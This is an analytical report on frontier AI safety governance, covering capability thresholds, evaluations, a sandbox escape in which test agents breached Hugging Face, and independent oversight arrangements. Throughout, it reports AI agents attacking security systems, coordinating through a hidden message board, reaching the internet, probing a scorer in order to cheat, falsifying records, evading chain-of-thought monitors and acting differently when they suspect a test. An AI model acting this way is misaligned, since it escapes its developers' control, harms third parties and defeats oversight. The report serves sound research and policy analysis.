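Severe harm plausibly requires capability when the harm is a new biological weapon, because a model that knows too little biology can't help much. This is less plausible for harms that depend on scale. A mediocre model that gives the same bad advice to hundreds of millions of people could do more damage than a brilliant one with few users. OpenAI recognised this for persuasion in its first framework, where it worried that models could produce arguments of ordinary human quality at almost no cost.

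Capability is also a poor guide to what a model will do unprompted, so a framework that ranks models only by what they can do would miss differences in how they behave. In simulated tests, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below the Critical threshold and was tested without its normal safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of cases. Astra, which is more capable and above the threshold, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

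Measuring a model's capabilities in time to inform the decision to release it has proved difficult, especially in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though the results don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, which limits their use in deciding whether to release the newer models.

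OpenAI had the opposite difficulty with Astra, because its hardest biology tests were new and it was unsure where to set the pass marks. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and called several of them preliminary. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests:

| Test | Astra's best result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
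| How mutations change a protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which mammals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus and its host evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The gaps are reassuring only if the thresholds are in the right place, and a modestly lower threshold on the first test would have changed its result. Another test was faulty because the testers had left a variable name visible, and some earlier versions of the model used it to work out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI was right to retire that test, but it had previously used it to help judge whether models were Critical. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a low score harder to trust.

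Cybersecurity capabilities are easier to assess, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. OpenAI needed only a few days of results to raise the alarm about Astra. That was in time for a decision about release but late for one about development, since the model already existed and staff had been using it.

Whether developers will act on a result depends on what they would have to give up. OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that they sometimes will, because the company did much more than it needed to do to look careful. It delayed a flagship model and accepted monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

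But OpenAI was acting a few weeks after a public embarrassment, and the delay was short. Anthropic gave up its pledge when a longer pause began to look possible. The people who assess risks can also lose influence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, nothing in the framework would have stopped the company from disbanding it.

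The safeguards can weaken too. OpenAI relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it deserves credit for publishing its findings. But it had made monitoring a condition of developing Astra safely, and monitoring became less reliable with Astra, which needed it more than earlier models did.

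Thresholds work best when the danger is sudden and measurable and the necessary delay is only weeks. They work poorly for harms that accumulate, and nobody has yet seen a company keep to a threshold when doing so meant falling far behind its rivals.

### What developers disclose and whether they comply

Several organisations now grade developers on what they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 items, from training data to effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall reflects new companies and new questions, so the same developers may not have become less open by that much.

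The index also measures transparency, which is different from safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how websites can block it. This information is useful to publishers but unrelated to whether a model can help build a weapon.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gave no developer more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Both assessments depend on what the graders chose to count, and a company could raise its score by writing a longer document. But even the best frameworks evidently omit much that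 other dangerous industries treat as routine.

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It responded to the delay by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush.

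That explanation is believable, but companies can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter level of safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It published the change, and anyone can compare the two versions, which is more than most companies allow. By the end of May 2026, the policy had reached version 3.3, its third update in the roughly three months since the rewrite.

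System cards also change after publication. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card within four weeks of publishing it. One corrected health scores after staff found a mistake in the test set-up, and another added limitations to the section on alignment. Logging these changes is a sign of honest record-keeping, but people who relied on the card on release day had less accurate information than those who read it a month later.

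The card gives Astra's results on dozens of tests, but readers have to compare several documents to check whether OpenAI kept its own commitments. Each card could list every commitment in the framework, with evidence that the company had met it. Astra's list would have included the update that OpenAI had expected to finish before any model became Critical.

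## What tests can tell a reviewer, and models used before release

Frontier safety frameworks rely mostly on tests, as did OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer can also use evidence from monitoring a model in use and from incident reports.

### Evaluations, monitoring and incidents

In an evaluation, testers can create a dangerous situation, repeat it hundreds of times and compare models on identical tasks, all before release. But they can only test situations they have thought of, and they may miss rare behaviour. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, and a monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. A test of 500 runs would miss behaviour that rare about 73% of the time.

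Monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody planned to test, because it records what a model does on real tasks. However, it covers only the systems connected to it, and it can miss misconduct that looks innocent. OpenAI acknowledges that if a model does poor safety research, it is hard to tell from its actions alone whether it underperformed on purpose.

An incident proves that a harm is possible, but only after people have been harmed, and outsiders learn of it only if someone notices and discloses it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping containment, though other developers' models might also have escaped. Meta reported a case within weeks. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how open developers are as well as on how dangerous their models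 are.

Incidents can still show that a judgement based on tests needs correcting. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful to a reviewer only if the model behaves in it much as it would in use. Patients may behave differently when they know they are in a drug trial, but the drug itself doesn't change. A language model, however, can pick up clues that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient chance to misbehave, and may act differently as a result.

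Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has since found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%.

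In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo also had only three days for its testing.

A model that mentions testing less often isn't necessarily less aware of it. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned testing in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, and warned that the awareness might only have become less visible. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

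The forum post *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* compares two measures for Claude Opus 4.8. About 21% of the time, the model stated that it was being tested. When it saw a test transcript beside a real one, it picked out the test 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first figure probably understates what the model notices in an ordinary test. The second may overstate it, because the model has nothing to compare in an ordinary test, and *Measuring eval awareness* found that side-by-side measures are fragile.

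Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's own test with planted targets had found no attacks.

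Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the Institute's environment was simulated, so the model may have attacked on the assumption that there was no real victim. The Institute is still investigating this possibility. The result still matters because, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

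### Who the model thinks is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who appears to be testing it. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in August 2026, tested this using 280 invented and real user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. The researchers showed Claude each identity's name, email address and occupation, and kept the tasks the same. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

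The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

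They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and in 16 the fall was statistically significant. Because they chose her for the size of her effect on Claude, these figures don't apply to well-known researchers in general. When they repeated the full study on another model, GLM-5.2, she ranked only 45th, although well-known AI people still shifted its behaviour in the same direction.

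Older models often showed in their reasoning traces that they had recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of traces and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, but their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

Zhong and colleagues measured answers to fixed prompts and did not study agents doing long tasks. They also dropped some tasks after a pilot showed no effect, including one in which the model had to judge whether other models had cheated, so the shifts may be weaker on clear-cut questions. A shift of 1.4 points would rarely change the outcome of a review. The reasoning traces did not reveal the shifts, which is more worrying because reviewers use those traces to check whether a test was valid. Many tests also use invented names and companies, so they would miss behaviour that depends on real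 ones.

### Two remedies

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a disagreement between two researchers about sampling models' real interactions. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that nobody can trust test environments alone. He wants reviewers to find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

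Steinhardt's objection is decisive for any harm that must not happen even once. Chiodo's approach works better for frequent, smaller harms, such as an agent taking more access than it needs, because a reviewer can learn from the first cases and correct the rest.

OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks combines some of the advantages of both. It took real conversations from its staff's earlier work, kept everything up to the final turn, and had the new model complete that turn with simulated tools. When a judging model compared the real and simulated versions side by side, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The method also covers only the kinds of work that staff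 had already given to earlier models, so it cannot reveal problems with new uses.

### Why release is a late trigger

Reviewing models at release made sense when the main danger was misuse by outsiders, as with GPT-2, but an agent can do damage inside the company that built it before release. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let these models read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Without a release schedule, staff can modify an internal model continuously, so there may be no obvious version to review.

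Outsiders also have little chance of noticing a fault in a model used only inside a company, because the users, researchers and journalists who find problems in public products never see it. By the time the company releases a model, it may already have used that model to help design the next one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards used in its public products and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no general internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks exploited flaws in a shared internal service, exchanged messages through it and reached the internet.

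On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

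OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, agent activity caused an outage in the shared service. The security team rebuilt the service and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board.

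OpenAI already used automated monitors on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate supports Chiodo's argument for watching models outside planned tests, though the monitors were tuned with hindsight.

### What METR established

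METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

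METR's investigation also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the test answers, as early reports had said. They had already found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. The agents that worked together achieved things that no single agent could have, which a test of isolated agents would not have predicted.

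The findings are strong on the agents' conduct during one week in July but weaker as a review of OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) excludes the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach and OpenAI's response, among other matters, from its scope. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained details that the agents had falsified, although METR found only small cases.

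METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI…*. METR had already documented dozens more across the major developers.

### Which review would have applied

Almost no outside review would have applied before the break-in. The test had no human subjects for a research ethics committee to protect, and OpenAI had not submitted a paper to a conference. No customer was planning to use the main model, so nobody had to complete an impact assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal research prototype "not intended for release", so it would never have had a pre-release review.

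OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the safeguards its framework sets for development did not apply. Several experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models had already reached that level. They have a good case, because the agents had used previously unknown flaws to break into another company without being told to attack it. OpenAI could object that hundreds of agents had pooled their work, while the threshold describes a single model. But users can also run many agents at once, so a useful threshold would have to cover what a group of agents can do.

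The law would not have required much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duties for the most powerful models begin when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper add that the AI Act can also cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research and development. A research prototype under test has a good claim to that exemption. OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it.

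US state laws mainly require reports after an incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the laws' four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. It has since asked California to extend its law to models still in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

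Requiring review before internal deployment would be an improvement, but it might not have caught this case, because OpenAI was still testing its prototype. Review should start earlier, when staff first give a capable model tools and a computer to use them on. The reviewer could then treat the evaluation itself as an experiment that needs a protocol stating what the agents can reach, who is watching them, who can stop them, and what they should do when a task is impossible.

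OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use, which begins with a period of restricted access. It also monitors all training and evaluation that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own staff still decide whether a model has passed. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports to government on unreleased models, which would give officials some information before a release or an accident.

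### Reading a clean result

Suppose a developer reports that its model made no attacks in 500 test runs. The reviewer can use the same calculation as for the benefits office's 300 old cases to conclude that the true attack rate in that test is probably below 0.6%.

The estimate applies only to the version, instructions, tools and safeguards that the developer tested. In the UK Institute's test, a change in the instructions about internet access raised Astra's rate from 0.4% to 12%. After the break-in, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A test that found no problems with the public product would therefore have been little help in judging whether the ExploitGym runs were safe.

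Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than absolute rates. On the same coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated. This is fair evidence that Astra is the safer of the two for OpenAI's coding work, though it doesn't show whether Astra is safe enough. Some of the gap could also be explained by a model recognizing an evaluation without saying so.

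A reviewer could approve limited use of a model if testing finds no problems, monitoring is running, and a named person can stop the model. If the developer later adds internet access or lets many agents share a workspace, the reviewer should require a new test under those conditions.

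## Independence: company boards, hired auditors and embedded evaluators

A reviewer who finds a problem in a model's test results must be free to report it, and the report must be able to lead to changes. That depends on who appoints and pays the reviewer, what the reviewer may see and publish, and whether the reviewer can stop anything. Some of these five tests of independence matter more than others. A hospital appoints and pays for its own review board, but the board sees the whole protocol, and hospital officials cannot approve a study that it has rejected. No arrangement that AI companies have set up gives an outsider comparable power over a model.

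### Two early cases at Google

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned for that year. Google chose the members and did not pay them. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, a little over a week after announcing it and before it had met.

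The dispute was over the membership of Google's council, but the council's design was also weak. Four meetings were too few for members to learn much about Google's AI work, the council could only advise, and Google could abolish it as easily as it had created it.

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and write so fluently that readers think the models understand what they write. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and set conditions for staying. Google says it accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in March 2021.

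Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, said that the team had sought internal approval only a day before the deadline and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Those criticisms may have been fair, but a conference's reviewers could have raised them too. Google also had a commercial interest in large language models, and nobody outside the company could tell how much that had influenced its decision. In-house critics usually have excellent access, but their employer can block them from publishing and stop paying them.

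### Internal committees and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has much the same strengths and weaknesses. The company's leadership appoints its members and can overrule them. Staff warnings may also be ignored. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security went unheeded at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing.

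Anthropic has given some power to people outside its management. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's stock market filing, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees cannot directly own Anthropic shares. The trustees choose their own successors, and the company must notify them of some major decisions. If the trustees lost confidence in how Anthropic was handling risk, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive.

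That is real power, but it is a slow way to stop a dangerous release, and outsiders can't see how the trustees use it. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos complained of "near-total opacity". They pointed out that the trust's governing agreement was not public, trustees served one-year terms, and shareholders had little-understood powers to override them. The later filing cleared up some of this, showing that the trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it, and that a share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats.

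The short terms are less worrying than they look, because fellow trustees, not managers, decide who stays. Short terms do give a new trustee little time to learn how a frontier developer works. It is more worrying that the trust does not publish reasoned decisions, because the public cannot know whether it has ever disagreed with management.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. They want AI companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They also call for overseers who represent the public and apply standards from outside the company. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discuss the proposal in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*

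Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board after a run of scandals. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues recall in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that by 2018 people did not trust the company to protect users' rights, yet it alone decided what billions of users could say on its platforms. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, who helped to select the other members. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision. Users can appeal to the board, which publishes its reasoning, and Meta must obey its decision on the post in question.

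By the five tests, this is a better design than anything Google tried, but the board's binding power covers very little, and its policy recommendations are only advice. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but it could not have prevented the changes. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the board has avoided the hardest questions brought before it, which it was created to answer, and has offered no meaningful way to measure its own effect. If that is right, secure funding and published reasons are not enough to make a reviewer confront difficult questions.

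*Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on Suzanne Nossel's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what AI oversight would need. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Applied to AI, the idea is that a company should accept limits before it has a strong reason to escape them, and should not be able to remove them itself. According to Tech Policy Press, Nossel also objects that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. Meta's board, by contrast, has the power to make the company act and gives users a way to complain.

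AI developers would find the board's procedure harder to copy than its funding. Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so an appeal heard after release would come too late to prevent the most serious harms. A board would also need technical evidence from the developer to judge a model.

### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

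On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to get that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls on every frontier developer to embed a team of outside evaluators with continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei sees this as the first step in slowing AI development, since a promise to slow down means little if nobody can verify it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

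According to Krywko, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk assessment in 2025, it relied on test results, existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It gained more access in October 2026, when six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have also given it free access to models.

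Amodei compares the plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors are more independent than METR because they work for a public authority that can order changes, and the bank does not choose them. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, just as in February it dropped its pledge to pause.

Even bank supervisors can grow too close to the people they watch. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one employee described seeing this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, similarly objected that auditors who have a badge and a desk, and go for Friday drinks with the staff, will find it hard to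 criticise people who have become almost their friends.

Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He is probably right on both points, but they conflict, since an auditor can't question staff for months and remain a stranger to them. The practical response is to accept the contact and limit the harm to independence. Evaluation organisations could rotate their staff, and a second team that never enters the company's offices could check the first team's conclusions. Anthropic's announced terms include neither measure.

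The other objection is to redaction. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This goes too far, because a full account of how a model finds software flaws could help attackers. Some of the strongest advocates of outside evaluation also accept redaction. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, would allow redaction to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and critical intellectual property, if the process has a time limit. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and a word like "proprietary" is vague enough to allow that.

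In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all. Evelyn Aswad co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, and when the board rules against Meta, the company has to restore or remove a post. Anthropic, by contrast, does not have to act on METR's criticism. One could reply that published criticism can still influence employees, investors and legislators. That may be enough for a dispute about methods, but it offers little protection against a dangerous model that is about to be deployed.

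### What METR could publish in November

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November, and they support both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An embedded evaluator had publicly disagreed with its host about a threshold, which a captured evaluator would not have done. However, the disagreement was published almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect how Anthropic used the models in the meantime.

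METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

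Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, because publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up a race that the company says it wants to slow. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason. Edwards was right that this kind of decision is not purely technical. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would have been most useful.

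Redaction had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject in November was more commercially sensitive, and the evaluators had seen more. Evaluators can therefore share less of their evidence with anyone else as they get closer to a company's most valuable work.

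At present, the company that wants a redaction also decides whether it is justified. A neutral third party with the same access, whom neither Anthropic nor METR had chosen, could ease this problem by ruling on each disputed redaction and setting a date for releasing the material.

### Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic's second embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, including Claude, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025.

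The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, the same day as the evaluation deal. The letter would rule out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. It also forbids payment that depends on the findings and calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Accenture, which sells Claude-based services, appears to fail the first requirement. It may still do good technical work, and it has far more staff than METR, but a severe report on Claude could hurt those sales.

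Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators is a sensible precaution, especially if Anthropic lets them publish their disagreements. In announcing its deal with Accenture, Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

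### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four commitments: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

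Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

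Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published the first deadlines for these steps on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House set no deadline for finishing an audit.

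Dates make the accord easier to check, since a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have visibly missed a deadline. But the order is odd, because the auditor is due a month before the standards, which each company writes for itself. The board committee could also meet before the auditor has reported anything, and would then have to rely on management's account when reviewing compliance. The companies could fix this without changing the accord by asking the auditor to comment on the draft standards and give the committee an interim report in person.

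### Why a client can pay a financial auditor

An auditor hired under the accord will depend on its client for money, as financial auditors have for generations. Investors tolerate this in financial auditing because of other safeguards. A listed company in the United States must have an audit, so it can't escape a critical auditor by having none. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets the fee. The auditor applies accounting standards that the client did not write, and another accountant can check the work. A public body inspects audit firms, and investors may sue them. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts can leave the company in serious trouble with regulators and lenders.

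Several of these protections came after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Accenture's position at Anthropic looks more like the system before that law. The later rules are not foolproof. The German payments company Wirecard passed its audits for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

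| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may publish | What the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google | Nobody (unpaid) | What Google presents | Google planned to publish a summary | Nothing |
| Google's ethics researchers, 2020 | Google | Google | Internal work | Papers that Google approves | Nothing |
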